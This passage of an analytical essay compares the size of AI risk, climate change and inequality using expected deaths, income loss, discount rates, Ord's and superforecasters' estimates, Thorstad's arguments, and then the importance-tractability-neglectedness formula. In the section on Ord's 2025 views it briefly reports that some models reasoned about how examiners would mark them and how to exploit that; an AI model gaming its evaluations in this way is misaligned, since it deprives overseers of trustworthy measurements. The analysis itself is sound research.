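
Inequality might also matter less if everyone were rich. TBPN Digest's *AI, inequality, and the 22nd century* (2026) reports that the technology writer Ben Thompson asked whether it matters at all once robots make everything people want. By Sen's measure, if the Gini rose from 0.42 to 0.95, average income would have to rise to 11.6 times its starting level (0.58 ÷ 0.05) to leave welfare unchanged. Growth of 2% a year would fall far short of that by 2100, but full automation might bring much faster growth. Even then, people might suffer from comparing themselves with the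 owners, the effect Kondo looked for in Japan.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economic arguments about AI's future often rest on unstated assumptions. An important one here is that people remain in control and still own the machines. If AI killed everyone, there would be no inequality, so an estimate of AI's total harm should multiply the harm from inequality by the probability that people survive. A 3% chance of extinction would reduce the estimated harm from inequality by only 3%.

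### Data centres and the climate

AI's effect on emissions is easier to measure. The most widely used figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (IEA, 2026) puts data centres' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects 950 in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency's newer projection is 1,000 terawatt-hours and that data centres designed for AI account for three-quarters of the increase. Data centres also store files and stream films, so their totals overstate AI's consumption.

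The IEA's *AI and climate change* gives data centres about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, out of 35,000 million tonnes from burning fuel worldwide:

180 ÷ 35,000 = 0.5%

The 2026 report projects about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 1% of the 2024 world total. Slides from the IEA (2025) gave 500 million tonnes, or 1.5% of energy emissions, as a possible level for 2035. Emissions depend heavily on where companies build data centres. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that by 2030 gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States, and coal will supply about half in China.

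If data centres emitted 350 million tonnes every year until 2100, the total would be about 26 billion tonnes. At 0.1°C for every 200 billion tonnes, that would add 0.013°C of warming. Under the power rule fitted to Bressler's totals, this warming would raise the central estimate of 17 million deaths by about 2%, or roughly 320,000. That is a serious harm, but counting those deaths under AI instead of climate change is unlikely to change how the two problems rank.

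AI could also cut emissions, for instance by finding faults in power grids or helping factories waste less energy. OGN's *Digital Transformation* reports an IEA estimate that widespread use of existing applications could save 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, four times the 350 million tonnes from data centres. This estimate is closer to a potential saving than a forecast, because energy companies lack people with the right skills and only 10% of the world's electricity consumption is subject to open data policies.

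The IEA estimates that AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035, but also that faster economic growth due to AI could raise energy demand by 1–4%, which could use up the savings. Nobody can yet say whether AI will increase or reduce emissions overall. Any savings would be a benefit of AI, so they don't reduce its gross harm.

### Warming and the gap between countries

Some of the overlap between climate change and inequality has nothing to do with AI. Diffenbaugh and Burke (2019), in *Global warming has increased global economic inequality*, estimated that warming had increased inequality between countries by about 25% over half a century. They used more than 20 climate models to estimate how much human emissions had warmed each country. They then used earlier estimates of how hot and cool years affect economic growth to calculate what each country's output would have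 been without that warming.

Stanford University's *Climate change has worsened global economic inequality* reports that India's economy was 31% smaller than it would have been without warming, and Norway's 34% larger. The gap between countries still narrowed, but more slowly than it otherwise would have. Losses as large as India's are plausible only if heat slows growth rather than just lowering the level of output.

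Callahan and Mankin (2022), in *Globally unequal effect of extreme heat on economic growth*, found a similar pattern for heatwaves, which cost the poorest tenth of regions 8% of income per person a year and the richest tenth 3.5%. *A multi-model assessment of inequality and climate change* combines eight models and finds that climate damage raises the Gini index 1.4 points on average by 2100. *Climate Change Impacts on Within-Country Income Distributions* gives increases of up to six points, notably in sub-Saharan Africa.

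On Sen's measure, a 1.4-point rise in a country's Gini, from 0.40 to 0.414, reduces its welfare by 2.3%, on top of any loss from lower average income. Both losses can be counted as harm from climate change, because one comes from the fall in average income and the other from how income is distributed. But comparing climate change with the full harm from inequality would count the 1.4 points twice unless they were left out of one side.

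### Inequality as a cause of catastrophe

In *Economic inequality and the long-term future* (2021), Andreas Schmidt and Daan Juijn argue that income inequality within rich countries could make an existential catastrophe more likely. Where income is very unequal, a wealthy minority may bend laws and public bodies to its own short-term interests, and distrust makes it harder to agree on protection against shared dangers. Inequality may also increase political polarisation and therefore the risk of conflict, which encourages arms races in nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI.

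Schmidt and Juijn acknowledge that their evidence is thin. Polarisation in the US House of Representatives has tracked income inequality with a correlation of up to 0.95, but two trends that rise over the same decades will correlate strongly even if neither causes the other. Inequality could also lower existential risk. Rich donors pay for much of the research on that risk, and greater equality may bring dangerous technologies sooner if it speeds up growth. Schmidt and Juijn still think inequality is more likely to raise the risk than lower it, which is plausible, but nobody has a good estimate of by how much.

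They borrow Ord's term *risk factor* for something that raises the total risk by making other disasters more likely. Even a small effect could matter a lot. If inequality were responsible for one-thirtieth of a 3% chance of extinction from AI, its share would be 0.1 percentage points, or 8 million expected deaths. With the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, its share would be about 1 million. Those deaths are attributed to inequality if we count by cause and to AI if we count by outcome.

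### What the links do to "smaller"

AI's emissions barely affect its ranking against climate change. Its effect on incomes could decide its ranking against inequality, but the evidence is consistent with anything from almost no change in the income Gini to a level no country has recorded. Someone who says AI is a smaller problem than inequality should therefore say how much of future inequality they expect AI to cause. If they expect it to cause most of it, that is a reason to work on AI, particularly on who owns it and how governments tax it.

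## Comparing the size of the three problems

The easiest way to compare AI with climate change is to count expected deaths among people who live this century. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a 1% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 82 million expected deaths. That is almost the same as the 83 million deaths that Bressler projected with 4.1°C of warming. Dividing a climate death toll by 8.2 billion gives a *break-even probability*, the chance of extinction from AI at which the two problems would cause equal expected deaths:

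2.4°C of warming: 9 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.11%

2.8°C of warming: 17 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.21%

4.1°C of warming: 83 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 1.0%

The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median estimate of 3%, above all three figures. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is above the first two but below the last. The table also includes a tenth of that estimate.

| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Expected deaths | Compared with 9 million (2.4°C) | Compared with 17 million (2.8°C) | Compared with 83 million (4.1°C) |
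|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 246 million | 27 times | 14 times | 3 times |
| 0.38% | 31 million | 3.5 times | 1.8 times | 0.4 times |
| 0.038% | 3 million | 0.3 times | 0.2 times | 0.04 times |

The ranking therefore depends on the forecaster and the warming path. Present policies lead to about 2.8°C of warming, and at that level AI ranks first with either median. But with the superforecasters' estimate, its lead is less than twofold, much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

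These expected death tolls are also averages over very different futures. If the superforecasters are right, there is a 99.6% chance that AI doesn't cause extinction this century, while climate change will almost certainly kill millions. Climate change will therefore probably kill more people, even though AI may well have the higher expected death toll.

### What the death count leaves out

AI could kill a large part of humanity without killing everyone. The tournament's medians for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity were 12% among the experts and 2.1% among the superforecasters. Those figures include extinction, so subtracting the extinction medians gives a rough probability for the smaller disasters:

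experts: (12% − 3%) × 820 million = 74 million

superforecasters: (2.1% − 0.38%) × 820 million = 14 million

Adding these deaths brings the totals to about 320 million and 45 million. Both are probably too low, because such a disaster could kill far more than a tenth of humanity.

Climate change has a similar gap, because neither Bressler's totals nor economic models of warming include wars, mass migration or the collapse of states. In a discussion of the forum essay *The most important climate change uncertainty*, its author argued that a model that excludes collapse can't tell anyone how likely collapse is. The author added that this is no reason to think the risk is very high. We can still work out how high it would have to be. At 2.8°C, climate change would overtake the superforecasters' total for AI if the chance of a climate-driven collapse that killed a tenth of humanity were above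 about 3.4%:

(45 million − 17 million) ÷ 820 million ≈ 3.4%

That chance would have to be 37% to exceed the experts' total. A worried but reasonable person might accept the first figure, but 37% is hard to defend.

Age at death matters too. Heat mostly kills older people, while extinction would kill people of every age. If a typical heat victim loses 10 years of life and the average person alive today has 40 left, the 17 million climate deaths would mean 170 million lost years of life, and the superforecasters' 45 million AI deaths would mean 1.8 billion. But hunger, malaria and diarrhoea mostly kill young children. If the World Health Organization's projection for those causes held until 2100, the 15 million extra deaths would add 900 million lost years, at 60 years each, and bring the total for climate change to nearly 1.1 billion.

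Most of the climate deaths come late in the century, so people have decades to install cooling, move or become rich enough to protect themselves. Nobody knows when an AI disaster would happen. If it happened in the 2080s, the population might be around ten billion, and a 3% chance would mean 300 million expected deaths instead of 246 million.

Comparing death tolls leaves out the non-fatal harm from both warming and AI. Warming makes people ill and drives them from their homes, and people could lose their jobs, savings or political freedom because of AI. The worst non-fatal outcome, which no death toll can measure, would be a permanent loss of human control in which most people survived.

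### Adding inequality

We can count deaths from inequality only through its direct effect on health, which is disputed. If that effect is real, lowering the Gini index by 0.05 in every country would prevent about 1.2 million deaths a year, or 90 million over 75 years. If the effect has a 50% chance of being real, the expected number falls to 45 million, the same as the superforecasters' total for AI.

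Most of the harm from inequality is lost welfare rather than death, so it is easier to compare with the income lost to warming. By Sen's measure, lowering a country's Gini from 0.40 to 0.35 is worth as much as an 8.3% pay rise for everyone. The central estimate for warming of 2.8°C is a 7% loss of income in 2100. The gain from a lower Gini would come every year, while the loss from warming builds up slowly. If damage rises with the square of warming, and warming rises steadily from 1.4°C to 2.8°C, the average loss between now and 2100 is about 4%, or roughly half the yearly gain from this modest reduction in inequality.

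The high estimate of climate damage reverses the order. By the same method, a 30% loss in 2100 corresponds to an average loss of about 17.5%, roughly twice the 8.3%.

The 0.05 reduction is only a convention, and choosing a larger reduction would make inequality look like a larger problem. Sharing the world's income equally, without changing the total, would be worth as much as multiplying everyone's income by 2.4. Measured against that baseline, inequality would be by far the largest of the three problems for people living this century, although no policy could achieve complete equality. If the baseline were the 1980 distribution instead, worldwide inequality would cause no loss, because the poorest half's share of income has risen since then.

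To compare either income loss with deaths from AI, we have to decide how much income a year of life is worth. We can't determine this by observation, so Bressler had to choose a value to convert deaths into dollars. In his central case, a year of life is worth four times the average person's yearly consumption, but he also tried values from one to sixteen times.

The same rates work here if we treat income and consumption as equal. Between now and 2100, a constant population of 8.2 billion would live for 615 billion person-years. An 8.3% loss over that period is equivalent to 51 billion years of income, and a 4% loss to about 25 billion. If a year of life is worth four years of income, inequality costs:

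51 billion ÷ 4 = 12.8 billion healthy life years

Economic growth doesn't change the result, because the value of a year of life rises with income. For AI, the experts' 320 million expected deaths, at 40 years of life lost per death, also come to 12.8 billion years. The climate column combines lost income with the 1.1 billion years of life lost to early deaths.

| Value of a year of life | Inequality | Climate change, 2.8°C | AI, experts | AI, superforecasters |
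|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year of income | 51 billion | 26 billion | 12.8 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 4 years of income | 12.8 billion | 7.4 billion | 12.8 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 16 years of income | 3.2 billion | 2.6 billion | 12.8 billion | 1.8 billion |

The tie in the middle row is a coincidence, and a slightly different baseline would break it. More importantly, the figure for inequality falls by a factor of sixteen across the rows, while the figures for AI stay the same because they include only deaths. People who value survival far more than income will therefore tend to put AI first. With the superforecasters' estimate, however, inequality is larger than AI at every rate in the table.

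The case for ranking inequality first is therefore stronger than the case for climate change if we count only this century and include income. The case for inequality depends on Sen's measure, which someone who cares only about deaths or extreme poverty would not accept.

### Ord's estimates and their critics

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He gave 1 in 10 for "unaligned" AI (systems whose goals conflict with human ones), 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war. His estimate for all dangers combined was 1 in 6.

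Ord's estimates can't be converted directly into expected deaths, because they also cover outcomes that leave survivors, such as a permanent dystopia or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. But his estimate of the risk from AI is a hundred times his estimate for climate change, a far wider gap than the one in expected deaths.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gave no new risk estimates. He had rounded his old estimates, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none of them had moved that far. He did say which way they had moved, and that the risk from climate change had fallen for two reasons. Emissions were no longer close to the worst of the standard scenarios, and scientists had narrowed the range for how much warming follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The likely range had been 1.5–4.5°C for forty years, and the UN's climate panel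 now gives 2.5–4°C, with a 95% chance that the true value is below 5°C. The narrower range lowered the existential risk because most of that risk came from the extremes.

Ord did not find that the risk from AI had clearly risen or fallen. Companies were racing each other, which made cutting corners on safety more likely, but governments had started to take the danger seriously. The shift to language models had mixed effects. Earlier systems were trained to win games, with no information about human values, whereas language models were trained on vast amounts of human writing about right and wrong. Language models were also not *agents* (systems that act to achieve goals) unless someone made them so.

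The last point has since weakened. In the podcast *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord said that companies now also train language models by rewarding them for success at tasks, which makes them more like agents again. He said some models had reasoned about how their examiners would mark them and how to exploit that. In 2020 he had called the case for existential risk from AI the most speculative of any major risk in the book. By 2025 he thought it was less speculative, though he still thought progress might stall or controlling AI might turn out to be fairly easy.

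Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), the forum writer MichaelA thought this range was too narrow and suggested that the estimates could be off by a factor of ten to fifty. One reader replied that the factor of three may come from rounding, since rounding to the nearest power of ten can change a number by a factor of up to about 3.2 (the square root of ten).

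The size of the possible error decides how much the comparison can bear. If the AI estimate is three times too high and the climate estimate three times too low, AI is still about eleven times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe:

(10% ÷ 3) ÷ (0.1% × 3) ≈ 11

Tenfold errors in the same directions would make the two risks equal, at 1 in 100 each. AI would therefore still be the larger risk if the estimates were off by as much as Ord admitted they could be, but it might not be if they were off by as much as his critic thought reasonable.

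MichaelA also couldn't tell whether "unaligned AI" covered only systems that seize power, or also systems that make catastrophic mistakes while trying to obey and systems that faithfully serve a tyrant. If Ord meant only the first, his estimate for AI as a whole should be higher than his figure for unaligned AI. In his section on pandemics, Ord discusses the help AI could give someone designing a virus, so adding his 1 in 30 for pandemics to another author's estimate of AI risk may count some of the same risk twice.

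A more basic complaint is that no data supports the numbers. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted to past deaths from AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people worry about. The data therefore can't confirm or refute Ord's figure. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that an estimate of 10% over a few decades would make AI a top priority, which is why they insist that someone first show the estimate is reliable.

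Ranking guesses also creates a bias, because the highest ones are more likely to be overestimates. Suppose ten dangers each carry a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and someone overestimates five of them by a factor of ten and underestimates the rest by the same factor. The five at the top of the list will have estimated risks of 1 in 100, ten times the true risk. AI is at the top of Ord's list and is among the hardest risks to estimate, so its figure may well be too high for this reason.

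People have agreed more about the climate figure. In its climate change problem profile, 80,000 Hours guessed that warming adds at most about 1 in 1,000 to existential risk by making other disasters more likely. A reader replied that this indirect risk deserved more attention than direct extinction, which almost no serious researcher expects. That seems right. Neither Ord nor 80,000 Hours has a detailed model of how warming could lead to war or collapse.

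### Why future people change the ranking

Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. If only deaths matter, the second war is about 1% worse, because it kills 82 million more people. Parfit thought it was far worse than that, because it would also prevent all future lives. After the first war, the survivors could rebuild, and generations of their descendants might follow for millions of years.

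The numbers become very large even with modest assumptions. If 8.2 billion people were alive at any time for the next 10,000 years, they would live for 82 trillion years in total. A 0.38% chance of losing all that is an expected loss of:

0.38% × 82 trillion = 312 billion life years

That is 24 times the 12.8 billion for inequality, and more than 170 times the superforecasters' total when we counted only people living this century. Some estimates of the number of future people are much larger. *Three Mistakes in “Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk”*, an essay that defends work on extinction, cites one of 10⁵².

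If future people count as much as people alive today, the harm from heatwaves and unequal wages this century is a small part of the total. The ranking then depends almost entirely on which problem is most likely to end humanity's future. The length of that future hardly affects the ranking, because it multiplies the figures for AI and climate change equally. Ord estimates the risk at 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for climate change, which makes AI a hundred times as large a problem. Replacing his AI estimate with the superforecasters' 0.38% reduces the ratio to about four, although his climate estimate includes collapse without extinction and their figure doesn't.

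If the chance of extinction from AI were 0.038%, climate change would come first. But someone who thinks even the superforecasters overestimated the risk from AI tenfold would probably also doubt Ord's figure for climate change.

Other kinds of lasting harm can matter nearly as much as extinction. According to *Climate Change & Longtermism*, a book-length report, the most likely rise in sea level on current policy is 75 centimetres this century but 10 metres over 10,000 years. People would have a very long time to move away from the coast, so this is much less serious than extinction. A permanent increase in inequality could be worse. If four years of income are worth one year of life, a permanent 8.3% loss of income would destroy about 2% of the value of every future year, not far below the expected loss from a 3% chance of extinction. This can be left out of the comparison because today's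 income gaps probably won't last for thousands of years, whereas extinction certainly would.

### Discounting the future

One way to resist this conclusion is to give less weight to later lives. With a discount rate of 1% a year, a life a century from now counts for 37% as much as one today. Dividing the yearly population by the discount rate gives the total that extinction today would destroy:

8.2 billion ÷ 0.01 = 820 billion life years

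This is only two and a half times the 328 billion years that people alive today have left to live. With the experts' probability of 3%, the expected loss is about 25 billion life years, and AI still ranks ahead of inequality. With a probability of 0.38%, the expected loss is 3 billion life years, and inequality comes first.

Economists have two different reasons to discount lives. The first is impatience, or caring less about a harm because it is further away in time. This is hard to defend over long periods. At 1% a year, one death today would matter more than 20,000 deaths in a thousand years, although the later victims would lose just as much. (Discounting future *money* is a separate matter, because an extra dollar does less good for people who are richer.)

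The other reason is that future people may never exist, since some disaster may end humanity first. The economist Nicholas Stern put that chance at 0.1% a year. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to the philosopher David Thorstad, notes that another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought Stern had exaggerated it at least tenfold. Stern's rate gives humanity an average of 1,000 more years, and a tenth of his rate gives 10,000. Someone who finds both equally believable should expect 5,500 years, which corresponds to a rate of 0.018% a year. That rate is much closer to Ng's than to Stern's because nearly all the expected future lies in the case where Ng is right.

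| Yearly discount rate | Life years lost in extinction | Expected loss at 3% | Expected loss at 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 820 billion | 25 billion | 3 billion |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 8.2 trillion | 246 billion | 31 billion |
| 0.01% (Ng) | 82 trillion | 2.5 trillion | 312 billion |

AI ranks first at both Stern's and Ng's discount rates, whichever median is used. Discounting therefore changes the ranking only if the rate includes a large discount for delay itself.

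### Views on which creating people has no value

Jecker and colleagues reject the argument for a different reason. They hold that people who never exist are not wronged, so extinction is bad because of the people it kills, not because of the people it prevents from being born. On this view, Parfit's second war is about 1% worse than the first in lives lost, and the three problems are again compared by their effects on deaths and incomes this century.

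Extinction could still be worse than the deaths alone. It would leave people's projects unfinished and end every family and culture, along with all art and science. Many people would want these to continue even if they saw no value in creating extra lives. Nobody has a convincing way to convert that loss into life years, but it is unlikely to be thousands of times as great as the loss from the deaths.

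A strict version of this view also removes some of the harm from climate change. Climate policy affects where people live and work, and so which couples meet and which children they have. A child born in 2090 in a hot world would probably not have existed in a cooler one, so it is hard to say that the warming made that child worse off. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*. Most deaths from heat would still count, because a 75-year-old who dies in 2095 was born in 2020, but the deaths of young children from hunger late in the century would not. Few people accept this result. Most would rather count everyone who will actually live equally, which is the rule behind the figures for this century.

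### Small probabilities of vast losses

If the future could hold 10⁵² people, lowering the risk of extinction by one chance in 10⁴⁰ would save a trillion expected lives. Taken literally, this calculation implies a project with almost no chance of working could be more important than ending malaria. Many philosophers call this *fanaticism* and take it as a sign that something is wrong with multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes.

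The objection is sound against the one chance in 10⁴⁰, but it barely changes AI's ranking. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 260, and even a tenth of that is 1 in 2,600. People buy insurance against risks of that size. The argument also doesn't require 10⁵² people, since a future of 10,000 years at today's population would put AI first with either median.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability that humans will survive for a billion years. If he is right, the argument doesn't depend on a tiny probability of a long future either, as a sceptic might claim. One donor or researcher may be able to change the risk only by a tiny amount, but that affects the value of extra money or work on the problem, not the problem's size.

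### Thorstad's argument from continuing risk

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count fully. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that people who think existential risk is very high should see less value in reducing it.

In his simplest model, every century is worth the same amount, *v*, and carries the same chance of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is the sum over all the centuries that humanity might survive:

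*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose we reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* but can't affect later ones. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*, from 1 − *r* to 1 − *r* + *fr*. Everything that follows becomes more likely in the same proportion:

gain = [*fr* ÷ (1 − *r*)] × [*v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*] = *fv*

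Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction has the same value however high the risk is. Halving it from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, and removing it completely is worth one extra century. This is because people saved from one disaster would soon face another. Removing a single percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20%, and half a century when it is 2%.

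This makes reducing existential risk much less valuable than a future of trillions of lives suggests, but a century is still worth a lot. At today's population it contains 820 billion life years. If the total risk is 20% and AI accounts for 3 percentage points, removing AI's share is worth:

(3 ÷ 20) × 820 billion = 123 billion life years

That is almost ten times the figure for inequality. At 0.38% the result is about 16 billion, only slightly more than the 12.8 billion for inequality. A constant risk of 20% a century works like a discount rate of about 0.2% a year, so the results fall between those for 1% and 0.1%.

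Thorstad also tested more generous assumptions. If the second century is worth 2*v*, the third 3*v*, and so on, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century when the risk is 20% and fifty centuries when it is 0.2%. If instead an action cut the risk by 10% in *every* century, it would still be worth only five-ninths of a century at a risk of 20%.

The best reply is what Thorstad calls the *time of perils* hypothesis, that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this risk only for a weekend and has a 64% chance of surviving, so it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do.

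The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by 10% if the risk is 20% during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 26.9 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

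Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But several countries contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would make each of their governments responsible for at most twenty times as many lives. That would give them a stronger reason to prevent extinction, but not nearly enough to reduce the risk as much as the hypothesis requires. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as societies get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the largest risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that countries tend to leave each other to pay for global safety.

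He sets aside the argument most relevant to AI, which is that a very capable AI system under human control might help manage every other danger and so end the perilous period. If that is plausible, surviving the arrival of advanced AI would be worth much more than surviving an ordinary dangerous century.

A reader of Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objected that even a constant risk of 0.01% a century makes survival for ten billion years practically impossible, and found it absurd to be so certain of extinction. The reader argued that we should average over the possibilities because nobody knows the long-run risk. If there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, that possibility alone makes the 10% cut in risk worth 16 centuries. Thorstad's argument therefore requires near-certainty that risk will stay high. However, averaging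 makes the result depend on an unlikely and very good future, and people worried about fanaticism distrust that kind of reasoning.

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that other common errors also inflate the value of preventing extinction, and that correcting them could leave it too low to justify the priority many philosophers give it. In his simple model, extinction is not astronomically more important than everything else, but AI still ranks first at 3%, because that ranking requires only a much weaker claim.

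### Which problem comes first

The table shows which problem is largest under each set of assumptions. The AI columns include the smaller disasters as well as extinction, and the last column divides both of the superforecasters' estimates by ten. Inequality means the harm up to 2100 from a Gini coefficient 0.05 higher than it could be. Only the third row counts deaths from inequality.

The rows that include future people are based on 2.8°C of warming and the central estimate of climate damage. They also use Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change, and an exchange rate of four years of income to one year of life. Anyone who sees no value in creating people can ignore those rows.

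| Assumptions | AI experts (3%) | Superforecasters (0.38%) | A tenth of that (0.038%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths this century, 2.4°C or 2.8°C | AI | AI | Climate change |
| Deaths this century, 4.1°C | AI | Climate change | Climate change |
| Deaths this century, 2.8°C, with an even chance that inequality kills directly | AI | AI and inequality level | Inequality |
| Deaths and income, a year of life worth 1 year of income | Inequality | Inequality | Inequality |
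| Deaths and income, a year of life worth 4 years of income | AI and inequality level | Inequality | Inequality |
| Deaths and income, a year of life worth 16 years of income | AI | Inequality | Inequality |
| Deaths and income, 4 years of income, high climate damage | Climate change | Climate change | Climate change |
| Future people, discounted at 1% a year | AI | Inequality | Inequality |
| Future people, discounted at 0.1% a year | AI | AI | Climate change, narrowly |
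| Future people for 10,000 years, no discounting | AI | AI | Climate change |
| Future people, constant 20% risk each century | AI | AI, narrowly | Inequality, narrowly |

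## Combining size, tractability and neglectedness in one formula

The largest problem isn't necessarily the one where the next dollar would do the most good. According to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, ageing causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, and only a tiny number of research institutes study its physical causes. But many scientists think ageing is very hard to prevent, so extra money might achieve little. Vaccinating children works extremely well, but governments and large foundations already pay for it, so a new donor may find few cheap opportunities left.

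A donor therefore has to weigh a problem's size against its tractability and neglectedness. The usual method comes from donors who had to choose between very different causes.

### Origins

Holden Karnofsky developed the approach around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. He looked for causes that were important, tractable and "uncrowded". The forum article *ITN framework* (short for importance, tractability and neglectedness) traces the idea through several posts and an interview from May 2013 to May 2014.

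Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the three factors a mathematical form in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He wanted to know how much good research does when nobody knows how hard the question is, as with nuclear fusion. He derived a formula for the expected benefit per dollar and found that it resembled the three factors that GiveWell and 80,000 Hours were already using. Some people count this in favour of neglectedness, because he had not designed the model to produce it.

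80,000 Hours published a scoring system based on his version in April 2016. A few months earlier, Wiblin (2016), in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, described the approach as an alternative to cost-effectiveness calculations when those are impractical. Philosophers and economists still use the approach. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, used it to argue that making the future better if humanity survives deserves about as much priority as ensuring that humanity survives.

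### How the units cancel

Cotton-Barratt's version defines each factor as a ratio:

size = good done ÷ % of the problem solved

tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources

neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When we multiply the three factors, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" cancel, leaving the marginal value, or good done per extra dollar.

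The table shows a calculation for two invented diseases. Doubling the money spent on either disease would remove a tenth of that disease, so each 1% increase in spending would remove about 0.1% of it.

| | Common disease | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy life years lost each year | 10 million | 1 million |
| Money spent each year | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Size: healthy life years per 1% solved | 100,000 | 10,000 |
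| Tractability: % solved per 1% more money | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness: % more money per extra dollar | 0.00000001 | 0.00001 |
| Healthy life years saved per extra dollar | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The common disease is ten times as large a problem, but a healthy life year costs $10,000 for the common disease and $100 for the rare one, so a dollar spent on the rare disease does a hundred times as much good. When two problems are equally tractable, the one that is ten times as large is the better choice only if it receives less than ten times as much money.

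### Logarithmic returns

The formula gives the right answer however progress depends on money, as long as all three numbers are correct. Dividing by the money already spent is most useful when returns are *logarithmic*, meaning that every doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. Suppose a field solves 5% of its problem by growing from $1 million to $2 million. The next 5% then costs another $2 million, the 5% after that costs $4 million, and the next costs $8 million. If *W* is the money spent and *a* is a constant, then:

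share solved = *a* × ln(*W*) + constant

extra share solved per extra dollar = *a* ÷ *W*

For problems of equal size and tractability, the value of the next dollar is therefore inversely proportional to the money already spent. If one problem has received a hundred times as much money as another, an extra dollar spent on it does a hundredth as much good.

In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt argued that this pattern is a reasonable first guess for fields that contain many different problems, such as an area of research or lobbying for a set of related policies. People tend to take the cheapest opportunities first, so later ones cost more. He claimed only that the pattern holds over a reasonable range. It must fail when spending is close to zero and once the problem is solved.

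A single research question can follow the same pattern if nobody knows how hard it is. Suppose a vaccine might cost anything from $1 million to $1 billion to develop, and each tenfold range is equally likely to contain the true cost. Before work starts, each doubling of the budget within that range has about a 10% chance of being the one that produces the vaccine. According to Cotton-Barratt, his colleague Max Dalton used these methods to estimate that well-targeted research on neglected diseases could do more good per dollar than the best health programmes then open to donors.

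80,000 Hours measures *W* by yearly spending, which is easy to find but can mislead. A field that was well funded for decades and then lost its funding will look neglected, although earlier researchers may already have made the easy discoveries.

It also uses the effect of *doubling* the resources, because that is easier to imagine than the effect of a 1% increase. This slightly undervalues a small donation, since the first dollars of a doubling do more good than the last. If returns are logarithmic, the estimate is about 31% too low. A reader of an essay criticising the formula gave the example of villagers who each receive $2,000. An extra $1,000 each would add 3 units of wellbeing per person, but the formula gives 2.5 when it is based on doubling the grant to $4,000. Errors of this size hardly matter when problems differ by factors of a hundred.

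Not every problem has diminishing returns. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, considered a problem in which every dollar buys the same progress. Doubling a large budget then solves more than doubling a small one, so the problem seems to become more tractable as it gets more crowded. The falling neglectedness cancels this out and the final answer is still correct, but neither factor means much alone. They suggest replacing neglectedness with *leverage*, which compares progress from the next dollar with average progress:

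progress per extra dollar = (whole problem ÷ total cost of solving it) × leverage

If solving a problem would cost $100 million in total, an average million solves 1% of it. If the next million would solve 3%, the leverage is 3. Leverage works for any pattern of returns, but it requires an estimate of the total cost of solving the problem. For a research problem such as making advanced AI safe, this cost may be harder to estimate than the effect of doubling today's effort.

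### The scoring tables

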